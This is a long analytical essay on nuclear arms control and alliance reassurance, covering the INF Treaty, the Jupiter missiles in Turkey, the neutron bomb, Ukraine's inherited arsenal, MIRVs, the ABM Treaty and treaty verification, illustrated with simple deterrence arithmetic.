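As the treaty came closer, some of its fiercest critics had spent years running American policy in Europe. Stars and Stripes (1987) reported that General Bernard Rogers, NATO's supreme commander since 1979, regarded the loss of the 108 Pershing IIs as the main danger and accused the Reagan administration of easing him out of his job over such disagreements.

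Rogers based his case on the weaknesses of the weapons NATO would have left, which he described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Maintaining credible deterrence in Europe* that April. Soviet air defences would shoot down many aircraft, and NATO needed the same aircraft to fight a conventional war. Even with refuelling, the F-111 bomber could reach only the western edge of the Soviet Union. Cruise missiles at sea might not be in the right place when a commander wanted them. Host countries had also shared the political risk of the land-based missiles, and fewer of them would share it if NATO relied on aircraft.

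NATO could also call on American submarine missiles, but Rogers did not want to use them for a limited strike. Soviet commanders could not tell such a strike from the start of an all-out American attack, and might launch everything they had.

Rogers's objection that submarine missiles would spread the war too easily is at odds with the fear of decoupling. Europeans had wanted American missiles on their soil so that Moscow would expect a war in Europe to spread to the United States. Both concerns are reasonable. A weapon likely to start an all-out war threatens the attacker with more destruction than a limited one, but a president will be more hesitant to use it. The Pershing II was supposed to fall somewhere in between, and nobody could say how much deterrence that added.

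Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger attacked the proposed agreement in a joint newspaper article the same month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Spurns Nixon, Kissinger View*, they warned that removing the missiles "would simply make Europe safe for conventional war" unless the Soviet Union also cut its armies. They also wanted the SS-20s removed from Asia. Nixon told Time magazine that Gorbachev was accepting such an uneven deal because he wanted to separate the United States from Europe. Nixon had this worry as early as 1969, when he told his advisers that the American nuclear umbrella was no longer there.

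Adelman, still the arms control director, called the demand for cuts in armies a "killer amendment". Talks on conventional forces had produced almost nothing in over a decade. He added that Soviet armies had been just as superior before the missiles arrived in 1983, so removing the missiles would only restore the earlier balance. But NATO had decided in 1979 that the earlier balance wasn't good enough. Adelman's better argument was that the Soviet Union would give up far more. The compromise then under discussion would have eliminated 1,335 Soviet warheads and 216 American ones. Shultz took the same view in TIME's *A Reply to Nixon and Kissinger*, urging that "we should collect our winnings".

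Gorbachev soon gave up the SS-20s in Asia, which met one of the two demands. Kissinger still objected after the treaty was signed, arguing that the Soviet Union could hit Europe with its longer-range missiles instead, while the United States had lost its capacity to retaliate from Europe. The second claim was exaggerated, since American aircraft with nuclear bombs were staying. And if Soviet long-range missiles could replace the SS-20s, American ones could replace the Pershings. Kissinger mainly doubted whether a president would fire those long-range missiles. He said as much in the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger Sees Shortcomings in Treaty*, where he called the problems "psychological" and thought it mattered that both Europeans and Soviets could see the missiles in Europe.

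Opinion among Europeans and soldiers was divided. Schmidt, who had done as much as anyone to get the missiles, wrote in May 1987 that the zero option was in Germany's interest. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Chief Endorses INF Treaty* reported that Rogers's successor, General John Galvin, told the Senate he could still deter an attack and defend Europe without the missiles. Neither general was neutral, since Galvin was working for the government that had negotiated the treaty and Rogers had just fallen out with it.

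When the Senate considered the treaty in early 1988, keeping the missiles would also have damaged the alliance, because the United States had already offered to give them up and the Soviet Union had accepted. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, thought the treaty left Europe somewhat more vulnerable and NATO somewhat weaker, but she supported it because rejecting it would make Europeans fear that nobody was in charge in Washington. In the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Defense Chief Brown Supports INF Treaty*, Harold Brown, who had been defence secretary in 1979, likewise warned that rejection would shatter European confidence. Even Rogers, who had called for the treaty's rejection on a Friday, said the following Monday that failing to ratify it could be disastrous for NATO. Kissinger also backed ratification.

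### What followed

NATO's commanders tried to make up for the loss by seeking more accurate short-range missiles and new nuclear weapons for aircraft, a programme they called modernisation. A writer in The New York Review of Books asked why governments were trying to regain through modernisation what they had just negotiated away. In May 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, President George H. W. Bush cancelled the planned replacement for the Lance, NATO's main short-range missile. That November, NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to equal limits on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, which was roughly what Nixon and Kissinger had said should come first.

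The absence of a Soviet attack on Western Europe after the missiles left is weak evidence about how much they had contributed to deterrence, because Gorbachev showed no sign of wanting to attack and the Soviet Union collapsed within four years. Rogers was probably right that NATO lost a useful option for a limited strike on Soviet territory. But the loss was small compared with the thousands of American warheads that remained. There were also real gains, since the SS-20s were gone and Soviet leaders no longer had to fear a strike that could reach their command centres in ten minutes.

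Those gains lasted only while Moscow complied with the treaty. Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. Some years later Washington found that Russia was developing a new ground-launched missile, the 9M729, with a range the treaty banned. The American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller recalls in The Foreign Service Journal (2020) that she raised it with Russian officials more than 20 times. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

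In July 2024 President Joe Biden and Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that an American missile battalion would come to Germany in 2026. It would bring Tomahawk cruise missiles with a range of more than 1,500 km and a new hypersonic missile called Dark Eagle, according to The Irish Times' *US move on long-range missiles creates problems for Europe* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *How Germany plans to fill deterrence gap after US shelves Tomahawk deployment* explains that the Tomahawks were meant to deter Russia from using the Iskander missiles it keeps in Kaliningrad, between Poland and Lithuania. Both American missiles carry conventional warheads, so they could not tie Europe to American nuclear forces as the Pershing II did. But they were a response to a familiar worry that Russia could hit Western Europe from its own territory, while Germany had nothing on land that could hit back at the same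 distance.

President Trump cancelled the deployment in May 2026. The Irish Times attributed this to his quarrel with Scholz's successor, Friedrich Merz, over the war in Iran. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) covered a report that Pentagon officials were worried about provoking Russia. Under either explanation, Washington gave up the planned missiles without getting anything from Moscow, whereas in 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to give up about two missiles for each American one.

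Germany is now trying to buy the weapons itself. Merz announced in July that he had agreed the purchase with Washington (Defense News, *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability*, 2026), but the two governments had still not completed the sale by October. Hoffmann estimates in *Germany's Tomahawk Procurement* that it would cover about 400 missiles. Six European countries are also developing their own missiles, but many experts do not expect these before 2035. NATO agreed to give up its missiles after four years, and replacing them is taking much longer. If the German purchase goes ahead, Washington will need Berlin's agreement to trade the new missiles away.

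## Does offering a weapon for trade make allies and adversaries doubt it?

An offer to trade a weapon might do damage even if the rival rejects it, because it suggests to allies and adversaries that the owner can manage without the weapon. The generals who opposed the INF Treaty worried instead about what NATO would lose once the missiles were gone.

An offer to trade away a weapon should lower an ally's confidence more when an uncommitted protector is much likelier than a committed one to make it. Suppose an ally thinks there is an 80% chance that its protector is committed to defending it. It also believes that a committed protector would offer to trade away the missiles on the ally's soil half the time, and an uncommitted one 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the offer should cut the ally's confidence from 80% to about 69%. But if the adversary would give up so much in return, or a replacement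 is so nearly ready, that even a committed protector would make the offer 80% of the time, confidence should fall only to about 78%.

The same loss of confidence matters more for allies than for the owner's territory. For example, an attacker that would gain 20 points from a conquest but lose 100 if the United States retaliated should hold back as long as it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. It might put that chance at 95% for an attack on American cities, so a fall to 85% would still deter it. But if it started at 25% for an attack on a distant ally, a fall to 15% would make the attack look worthwhile.

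Allies are also harder to convince than adversaries. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that the Europeans needed 95% to feel safe. Offering to trade a weapon may therefore frighten allies even when it creates too little doubt to tempt an adversary to attack them.

### The Jupiters in Turkey

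In October 1959 Turkey agreed to take 15 American Jupiter missiles (Seydi 2010, *Turkish American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis*). Three years later, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months if the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. Only nine American officials knew of the deal. The United States also removed 30 Jupiters from Italy to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous (Burr and Nuti 2023, *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

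The American ambassador in Ankara, Raymond Hare, had warned that the United States would lose much if the Turks thought it was trading off their interests "to appease an enemy". In December 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told his Turkish counterpart, İlhami Sancar, that the missiles were obsolete and that Polaris missile submarines in the Mediterranean would replace them. Burr and Nuti report that Sancar feared the change would hurt Turkish confidence in the United States and leave his country in a state of "aloneness".

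Turkey asked to put its own crews on the submarines. Washington refused and instead offered earlier delivery of F-104 fighter-bombers, cancelled planned cuts in military aid, and gave Turkish officers at NATO headquarters a part in choosing Polaris targets. The submarine Sam Houston called at Izmir on 14 April 1963, the day before the dismantling began, and an Ankara newspaper ran the headline "Submarine Which Scares Soviets Is In Izmir".

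These efforts largely worked. *The other missiles of October* (Nash, 1997) finds that the Turks resented being informed instead of consulted, but that the removal caused no serious rift with Washington and had a negligible effect on NATO. The French reacted most sharply. General Pierre Gallois, an adviser to President Charles de Gaulle, said that describing the deterrent's move out to sea as modernisation was "a swindle". But by the American chiefs' own figures, the Polaris missile was 27% more reliable and 25% more accurate than the Jupiter, and far more likely to survive an attack.

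The Turkish case cannot show how an ally would react to an open trade, because Washington denied making one. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, still found when he visited Rome in January 1963 that almost everyone he spoke to suspected a deal. İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister at the time, told its parliament in 1970 that Turkey had learned of one.

The trade was secret, but Khrushchev knew about it from the beginning. He made no move against Turkey afterwards, although he had other good reasons not to attack a member of NATO.

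### A thousand warheads for a tank army

In the Vienna talks on forces in Central Europe, which opened in 1973, NATO wanted the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks. It first offered to withdraw 29,000 American soldiers in return. In December 1975 it added 1,000 nuclear warheads, 54 F-4 aircraft and 36 launchers for Pershing missiles, according to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981). In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft told President Ford that the nuclear offer was a "make-weight" for the larger cuts NATO was asking of the other side.

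The United States gave up little by offering the warheads. It had 6,951 in Europe, and a Pentagon draft proposed removing about 2,000 of them on military grounds, half through the Vienna offer. In September 1975, two State Department officials warned Kissinger in *The DOD Modernization Program for Tactical Nuclear Forces in Europe* that the Soviets would be less likely to bargain if they knew many warheads were leaving anyway (Hartman and Stern, 1975). The officials also expected allies to search the plans for any sign that the American deterrent was being separated from Europe's defence.

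The following January, Kissinger and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld agreed not to change the nuclear force outside the Vienna talks until they had reviewed it, according to Wickham's *Memorandum for the Record*. The United States was now keeping warheads its military planners thought it could spare, partly so it could trade them.

Moscow replied in February 1976 by asking for equal withdrawals of tanks, nuclear-capable aircraft and missile launchers. This would have defeated the purpose of the American offer, which was to obtain unequal cuts in tanks and men. Soviet leaders were unwilling to give up an advantage in tanks to get rid of the American weapons, but their reply gives no sign that they thought those weapons were worthless.

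West Germany accepted the offer but fought hard against any ceiling on the other allies' nuclear weapons. It also suspected that some Pentagon officials wanted to take large numbers of warheads out of Europe with or without a deal. A paper attached to *Memorandum From the Counselor (Sonnenfeldt) to Secretary of State Kissinger* (1976) acknowledged that this suspicion was correct. German fears of "denuclearization" were therefore at least as much about what the United States might remove for nothing as about what it might trade. Washington had warned its allies of the trade well in advance, telling them in June 1973 that they might eventually have to offer nuclear cuts, according to a paper in the Ford Library.

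Calling a force a bargaining chip can help keep it in place. In the early 1970s, Senator Mike Mansfield campaigned to bring American troops home from Europe. According to Brady, the Nixon administration answered that it made no sense to withdraw troops for nothing when it could trade them for Soviet withdrawals. It used the same argument to dissuade European governments from cutting their own armies. Allies that worried about an American departure had reason to welcome the label, at least while the talks lasted.

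In December 1979 NATO dropped weapons from the first stage of its proposal at the Vienna talks. Two months later Britain's defence secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that NATO would unconditionally withdraw the 1,000 warheads it had promised to remove in the dual-track decision, even though Moscow had rejected the accompanying offer of missile talks (Hansard, 1980). These may not have been the warheads offered in Vienna, but NATO had offered the same number there, and the Soviet Union gave up nothing in return for their removal. The Vienna talks ended in 1989 without a treaty.

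### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead designed to kill with radiation and do less blast damage. NATO planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany. After the Washington Post drew attention to it in June 1977, it became deeply unpopular, and neither President Carter nor Chancellor Schmidt wanted to take responsibility for it. Carter wanted a European promise to deploy the weapon before he produced it. Schmidt wanted Carter to decide first and at least one other country to take the warheads too.

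An offer to trade helped bring the allies together. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis* (Van Dijk 2015) describes an American proposal of February 1978 to produce neutron warheads but forgo deploying them if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20. Schmidt's government would accept the warheads on German soil only after talks had shown that Moscow would concede nothing to stop their deployment. The British defence secretary, Fred Mulley, had already wondered whether the Soviets would give up anything for a weapon that nobody had yet produced.

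By mid-March American officials thought they had the allies' support, although the Dutch defence minister had resigned over the weapon and the Dutch parliament had voted against producing it. Carter then changed his mind, and on 4 April he asked the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, whether Bonn would deploy the warheads alone. Genscher could only repeat his government's conditions. Three days later, in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) deferred production and said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. The Soviet news agency Tass dismissed this as tactics, according to The Press' *Moscow* (1978).

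Schmidt was furious, because accepting the compromise had done him some political damage. He and Carter played down the quarrel in a phone call about a week later, according to the record published by the State Department, and Schmidt said the West German parliament had backed both their policies by a majority of 15. Robert Hunter, who worked on Carter's national security staff, thought the Germans had let Carter take the blame for their own reluctance. Viola's *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* disputes the usual explanations, which are European resistance and Carter's conscience, and argues that Carter thought the political damage outweighed the military benefits.

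On any of these accounts, the offer to trade did less harm than the way Carter abandoned the plan. The offer had made it easier for Schmidt to accept the weapon. Carter then withdrew the weapon after his allies had taken political risks for it and before Moscow had given anything in return. The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* also traced doubts about the alliance to how erratically he made the decision. The affair left NATO needing to prove that it could still agree on new nuclear weapons, which helped lead to the dual-track decision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* recounts that President Reagan later produced neutron warheads but kept them in storage.

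### Ukraine's inheritance

Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory without an ally to protect it in their place. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range warheads, 176 missiles and several dozen bombers were in Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament had already declared in 1990 that the country would not acquire nuclear weapons, which made it harder to hold out for large concessions later.

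In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia. In return it received fuel for its nuclear power stations, American help with dismantling the missiles, and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. The last warheads left in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

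People still dispute whether Ukraine could ever have used the weapons. Moscow controlled the launch codes. The missiles were designed to reach the United States, so they were poorly suited to nearby Russian targets, and Ukraine had no factories to maintain or replace the warheads. But Ukraine physically held the weapons, and it had skilled engineers and a plant in Dnipropetrovsk that had built Soviet missiles. Given time, it might have bypassed the codes or used the nuclear material to make new warheads.

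The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent, because nothing else would reliably protect it from Russia. Opponents replied that trying to take control of the weapons might provoke the attack they were meant to prevent. Ukraine would also have been isolated, since the United States and Russia both wanted the warheads removed.

Ukraine traded something closer to a chance to build a deterrent than a working deterrent. That chance had bargaining value because other governments feared what Ukraine might do with it. Russia's later invasions show that written promises were a poor substitute for protection, but they cannot show that Ukraine would have turned the weapons it inherited into a usable force. They are also weak evidence of what the offer to trade signalled, because Russia attacked long after the weapons were gone.

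### Arsenals that are not for sale

North Korea's government insists it will not make the same kind of trade. It often points to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been a way to disarm Libya before attacking it. In September 2022 Kim Jong Un said he would never bargain away his nuclear weapons, and the country's parliament passed a law on when to use them. A year later, parliament wrote the nuclear policy into the constitution.

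Such declarations make sense for a state with few other ways to deter a much stronger enemy. If Kim said what he would accept for the whole arsenal, other governments might conclude that more sanctions would make him settle for less. His generals might also wonder whether to rely on weapons that he could soon trade away. France had a milder version of this concern in the 1980s. It had no surplus weapons to trade, and it refused to let the superpowers count its small nuclear force in their talks.

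But a refusal to bargain can also be a bargaining position. By making it embarrassing for himself to back down, Kim encourages other governments to discuss something less than full disarmament. North Korea froze its plutonium production under a 1994 deal with the United States. In 2019 Kim offered to close its main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, in exchange for sanctions relief, but President Trump thought the offer too small. Kim has insisted that the arsenal itself is not for trade, but in September 2025 he said he was willing to talk if Washington stopped demanding that he give up his weapons.

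### Has arms control worn down allied confidence?

Trachtenberg and Payne (2025) argue in *The Impact of Arms Control Misconceptions on Extended Deterrence and Assurance* that decades of American restraint have made allies doubt American protection. In their view, the ABM Treaty left American cities exposed, so allies had to ask whether Washington would risk those cities for them. They also point to the loss of weapons that could have supported a limited response. The INF Treaty removed some, and President George H. W. Bush gave up most of the others in the early 1990s, but Russia did not do the same.

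Trachtenberg and Payne's best evidence of allied alarm comes from Asia. In 2009 a commission appointed by Congress warned that some Asian allies would be very concerned if the United States retired the nuclear version of its Tomahawk cruise missile, which submarines could carry. The next year, the Obama administration decided to retire it. Trachtenberg and Payne say the decision alarmed those allies, who thought the U.S. commitment to them was weakening as the threats they faced grew.

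These cases do not all support the same conclusion. The ABM Treaty did not create American vulnerability, because Safeguard could not have protected the cities against a large Soviet attack. Gallois, whom Trachtenberg and Payne quote, thought the American guarantee had been sound only while the Soviets could not strike the United States, which he said was before 1960. Bush's withdrawals and the retirement of the Tomahawk were not trades for binding limits, so they are better evidence against giving weapons up for nothing than against using them as bargaining chips.

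Trachtenberg and Payne come close to recommending bargaining chips. They think adversaries accept limits only when they fear the weapons they would otherwise face, and they want more short-range nuclear options in Europe and Asia. But they say the United States should decide what protecting its allies requires, and buy it, before it proposes any limits.

They also mention recent polls in which more people in some allied countries want to consider having their own nuclear weapons. In late 2021, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs surveyed 1,500 South Koreans and found that 71% wanted a national arsenal. But South Koreans also worry about North Korean missiles and Chinese power, so polls like this cannot measure how much arms control contributed. Researchers could test this better by telling some people that the United States had offered to trade away a weapon that protects them, telling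 others nothing, and comparing the two groups' confidence. For now, the case that such offers damage confidence rests on historical episodes in which offers, withdrawals and other bad news often came together.

The Turkish case supports the view that arms control and reassurance can go together. Washington sent a replacement, paid compensation and made the new force visible. It has tried similar methods since. In 2002 it agreed with Russia on a range of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads instead of a single number, partly so that it could adjust its forces if allies grew anxious. In 2023 it set up a nuclear consultative group with South Korea and sent a missile submarine to Busan, the first to visit the country in about four decades.

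Consultation works less well when an ally wants a particular capability and the United States has nothing comparable to offer. Even Polaris, a much better missile than the Jupiter, seemed remote to the Turks. Hare thought they needed something more tangible than port visits, and Washington eventually added aircraft and military aid. A country that trades away a weapon may therefore lose some of the benefit because it has to reassure the allies the weapon protected.

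## Do limits on advanced weapons weaken deterrence or make it more stable?

Allies can rarely measure how much protection they lose when the United States gives up a weapon. An adversary considering a first strike can more easily estimate how many warheads would survive to hit it in return. A limit strengthens or weakens deterrence depending on whether it raises or lowers that number. Missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles can both reduce the retaliation an attacker has to fear. The SALT I agreements of 1972 limited missile defences but not the number of warheads each missile could carry.

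### Two hundred missiles against a thousand

Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in silos and no other nuclear weapons. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo it targets, and each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo. Both warheads fail 4% of the time (20% × 20%), so the attack destroys 96% of the targeted silos.

| | One warhead per missile | Ten warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
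| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Silos it can target | 500 | 1,000 |
| Missiles it destroys | 480 | 960 |
| Warheads the attacker has left | 0 | 8,000 |
| Warheads the victim has left | 520 | 400 |

If each missile carries one warhead, the attacker disarms itself and leaves its victim with 520 warheads. If each carries ten, the attacker can destroy nearly all of the victim's missiles with a fifth of its own. A missile with *n* warheads destroys 0.48 × *n* missiles on average, so an attacker can expect to destroy more missiles than it uses once each carries at least three warheads.

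If each side had a defence that could stop 300 warheads, 9,700 warheads from a full attack of 10,000 would still get through. But if one side struck first and left the other with only 400 warheads, the attacker's defence would let only 100 of them through. A hundred warheads could still wreck a country, so striking first would tempt only leaders who thought war was coming anyway and would otherwise face thousands.

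The example makes the attack look easier than it would be. Leitenberg (2026) lists constraints on a real attack, including unreliable missiles, inaccuracy, and fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys the next. If an aiming error affects both warheads, they tend to miss together, so the second adds less than the example assumes. If each warhead had a 60% chance of success instead of 80%, the victim would keep 1,600 warheads instead of 400. The victim might also launch its missiles before the attack arrived, so the attacker would hit empty silos.

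Submarines matter even more. If each side has another 1,000 warheads at sea, where nobody can find them, the victim of the ten-warhead attack has 1,400 left and 1,100 get past the defence, so the attacker has gained very little by destroying the silos.

Aaron Miles (2023) argues in *Implications of China’s Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability* that submarines can even reverse the usual objection to MIRVs. Suppose a country keeps 1,000 warheads in silos. A rival that wants to aim two warheads at every silo needs 2,000 if each silo missile carries one warhead, but only 200 if each carries ten. In the second case, the rival can cover every silo and still have plenty of warheads for retaliation, so it has less reason to build more.

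Miles tests this in a model of three equal powers. Each needs a third of its warheads to do unacceptable damage to both rivals, and each also wants to target its rivals' missiles. If one attacking warhead destroys two warheads on average, 56% of each force has to be safe from attack. If silo missiles carry one warhead each and take two to destroy, nearly 80% has to be safe. Miles estimates that, excluding bombers, about 70% of the American force is safe when all the submarines are at sea. On an ordinary day, about half the submarines are in port and less than 40% of the force is safe, although submarines in port are so concentrated that a rival needs few warheads to target them.

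### What SALT I left free

Suppose each interceptor stops one warhead. In the ten-warhead example, cutting the defence from 300 interceptors to the 100 that the ABM Treaty finally allowed raises the number of retaliatory warheads that get through from 100 to 300.

A ban on MIRVs would have helped mainly by leaving the attacker with no warheads after a first strike, instead of 8,000. The victim's surviving force would have grown only modestly, from 400 warheads to 520. An attacker with 8,000 warheads in reserve can threaten to destroy the victim's cities if the victim retaliates. If both sides had only single-warhead missiles, only the victim could still threaten the other side's cities after a first strike.

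SALT I capped missile launchers but not warheads, which gave both governments a reason to put more warheads on each missile. The American negotiator Gerard Smith had warned in June 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*).

At first the freedom to add warheads suited the United States. In June 1972 a White House official calculated that American missiles could carry about 5,900 warheads under the agreement, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last for the agreement's five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs, which it began doing in 1974.

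By 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union each had about 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* (2010). By 1980 the American total was unchanged, but the Soviet total had reached 5,630, with more than half on the ten-warhead SS-18. Western analysts thought the SS-18s could destroy 65% to 80% of American silos, using two warheads on each, and have more than 1,000 warheads left over. According to an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense, such an attack would have required a couple of hundred Soviet missiles, much as in the example. Fear of this attack kept Washington looking for a safe place to base the MX.

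### Why nobody banned MIRVs

The United States and the Soviet Union could have monitored a ban on testing MIRVs without inspectors, by watching each other's missile flights. Krepon notes in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that an advisory committee told the Nixon administration this. The American proposal of 1970 still required on-site inspection. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, complained in his memoirs that Washington had concealed its opposition to a ban by insisting on a condition it knew Moscow would refuse. Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes his recollection of Kissinger joking that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something only the Americans had.

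Kissinger gave his reasons for not banning MIRVs in a 1983 Time article, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He said MIRVs were the only funded strategic offensive programme at a time when the Soviet missile force was growing fast. He had doubted that Soviet warheads would become accurate enough to threaten American silos, and he said Moscow had ignored hints that Washington would discuss a ban. His aide William Hyland later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept both a ban and a sharp limit on missile defences, and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

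Some officials also defended MIRVs as leverage for later negotiations. Krepon finds this laughable, because neither side traded away its bargaining chips during the SALT talks. A technological lead loses its bargaining value when the rival catches up, and the United States held on to its lead in MIRVs for too long. In 1970 it had MIRVs ready to deploy and the Soviet Union had not begun testing them, so it had something valuable to trade. By November 1974 the Soviet Union was deploying its own, and the most Kissinger could get was a common ceiling of 1,320 multiple-warhead missiles.

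Kissinger told reporters after those talks, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Krepon doubts that Kissinger had failed to foresee those implications. In 1969, the government's arms control agency had predicted that large Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978.

### Leaving the ABM Treaty

The limit on defences lasted for thirty years. Pentagon officials who hoped to build better defences one day had insisted in 1972 on a clause allowing either country to withdraw, according to *The Purposes of Arms Control*. On 13 December 2001, in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice. The treaty prevented him from building the defences he wanted against terrorists and small hostile states.

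In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the U.S. withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could penetrate defences. The White House welcomed his statement and agreed that the withdrawal did not threaten Russia (*Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal*, 2001). According to the Arms Control Association, Putin had been ready to modify the treaty but refused American proposals to leave it jointly. Earlier that year, Russian officials had warned that an American withdrawal could cause more than 30 other agreements to collapse.

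The collapse they predicted did not happen, although Russia dropped START II. The two countries agreed on lower limits for deployed warheads in 2002 and again in 2010. By the end of 2017, the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. Even if each had stopped a warhead, together they would have stopped less than 3% of the 1,550 that New START allowed Russia.

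Russia responded with new kinds of weapons instead of larger numbers. In March 2018 Putin unveiled several designed to get around missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and blamed the American withdrawal for them. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) also describes Russia's new weapons as a response to American capabilities, including missile defences and precise conventional weapons. Putin's two statements are easier to reconcile if Moscow was worried about what the United States might build later. President Trump's plan for a much larger defence, Golden Dome, gives Moscow more reason for that worry than it had in 2001.

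The withdrawal mattered more to China, which had only about 20 missiles able to reach most of the United States in 2001. If a first strike had left five of them, 44 interceptors would have had a fair chance of stopping them all. Acton and his co-authors report that Beijing, like Moscow, believes Washington is trying to undermine its nuclear deterrent. But China's vast new silo fields became public only in 2021, after relations with the United States had deteriorated for many other reasons. American defences are a plausible cause of the build-up, but we cannot tell from the dates how much they contributed.

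Some Americans now draw the same conclusion from other countries' defences. *The Case for Re-MIRVing America’s ICBMs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends putting extra warheads back on Minuteman missiles, partly as a hedge against better missile defences in rival countries.

### What an inspector can see

A limit reassures a government only if the government can check that the other side is complying, and checking can expose the forces that deterrence depends on. Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 mobile missiles, which are safe because the other side doesn't know where they are. If inspectors could see all 100 at once and report their positions, an attacker could destroy 96 of them with 200 warheads of the kind in the earlier example.

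Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is uncommon mainly because the monitoring needed to detect cheating can also make the monitored state less secure. In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. An agreement must give the watching state a good enough chance of catching cheating to make cheating not worthwhile, without revealing so much that the watching state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

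A simplified case shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state gains from cheating only if the chance of getting caught is below 60%, and satellites alone would catch it 30% of the time. Each military base open to inspectors adds ten percentage points, so the watching state needs access to three. If opening a third base would reveal enough to make an attack attractive, the other state can safely open only two, and no agreement is possible even though both governments would have preferred an agreement to none.

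In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. They could add inspectors until cheating was hopeless. Coe and Vaynman therefore think mistrust is not enough to explain why states fail to agree.

Their historical cases fit the argument well. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, and Britain objected partly because inspectors would have found out how low its stocks of war material were. In Iraq in the 1990s, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents, and the CIA had placed people in the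 inspection teams. When he obstructed the inspections, American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but he had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996.

The superpowers made the same calculation. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but by 1972 satellites could count silos without the other side's permission, which made SALT I possible. For the INF Treaty, the Reagan administration first demanded inspections anytime, anywhere, but backed away when officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The final inspection system included a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

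MIRVs are harder to explain in this way. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that the two governments should have been able to agree on a test ban if each side could have monitored it from a distance. They failed mainly because Washington wanted the weapon. It also asked for inspections it did not need, which is a way to block an agreement without opposing it openly. Gallagher, in *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, finds the same tactic in the 1980s, when some Reagan officials demanded inspections because they were confident that Moscow would refuse. A dispute over inspections can therefore reflect a real danger to a state's forces or hide a government's unwillingness to make a deal.

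Better technology may not help. Small satellites and artificial intelligence could make cheating easier to spot, but *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that the same information can help a state plan an attack. Careful inspection design can reduce the risk. Acton and his co-authors propose that Russia and the United States inspect nuclear storage sites that are supposed to be empty. The host could cover sensitive objects, and inspectors would use radiation detectors to confirm that the covers hid no warhead. Vaynman argues in a later book that political upheaval can also make an agreement possible, because a government that expects to be deceived may take a calculated risk on one with intensive checks.

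### The case against limits

Critics on the right think the history of SALT I discredits the theory behind it. Trachtenberg (2026), in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control*, a collection published by the National Institute for Public Policy, recalls the argument that Moscow would stop adding missiles once it no longer had American defences to overcome. Instead, the Soviet arsenal grew from about 2,500 strategic nuclear weapons in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. William Van Cleave, a former member of the American delegation, told the Senate in 1972 that the agreements accepted a larger Soviet threat than Washington had ever contemplated while restricting America's ability to cope with it.

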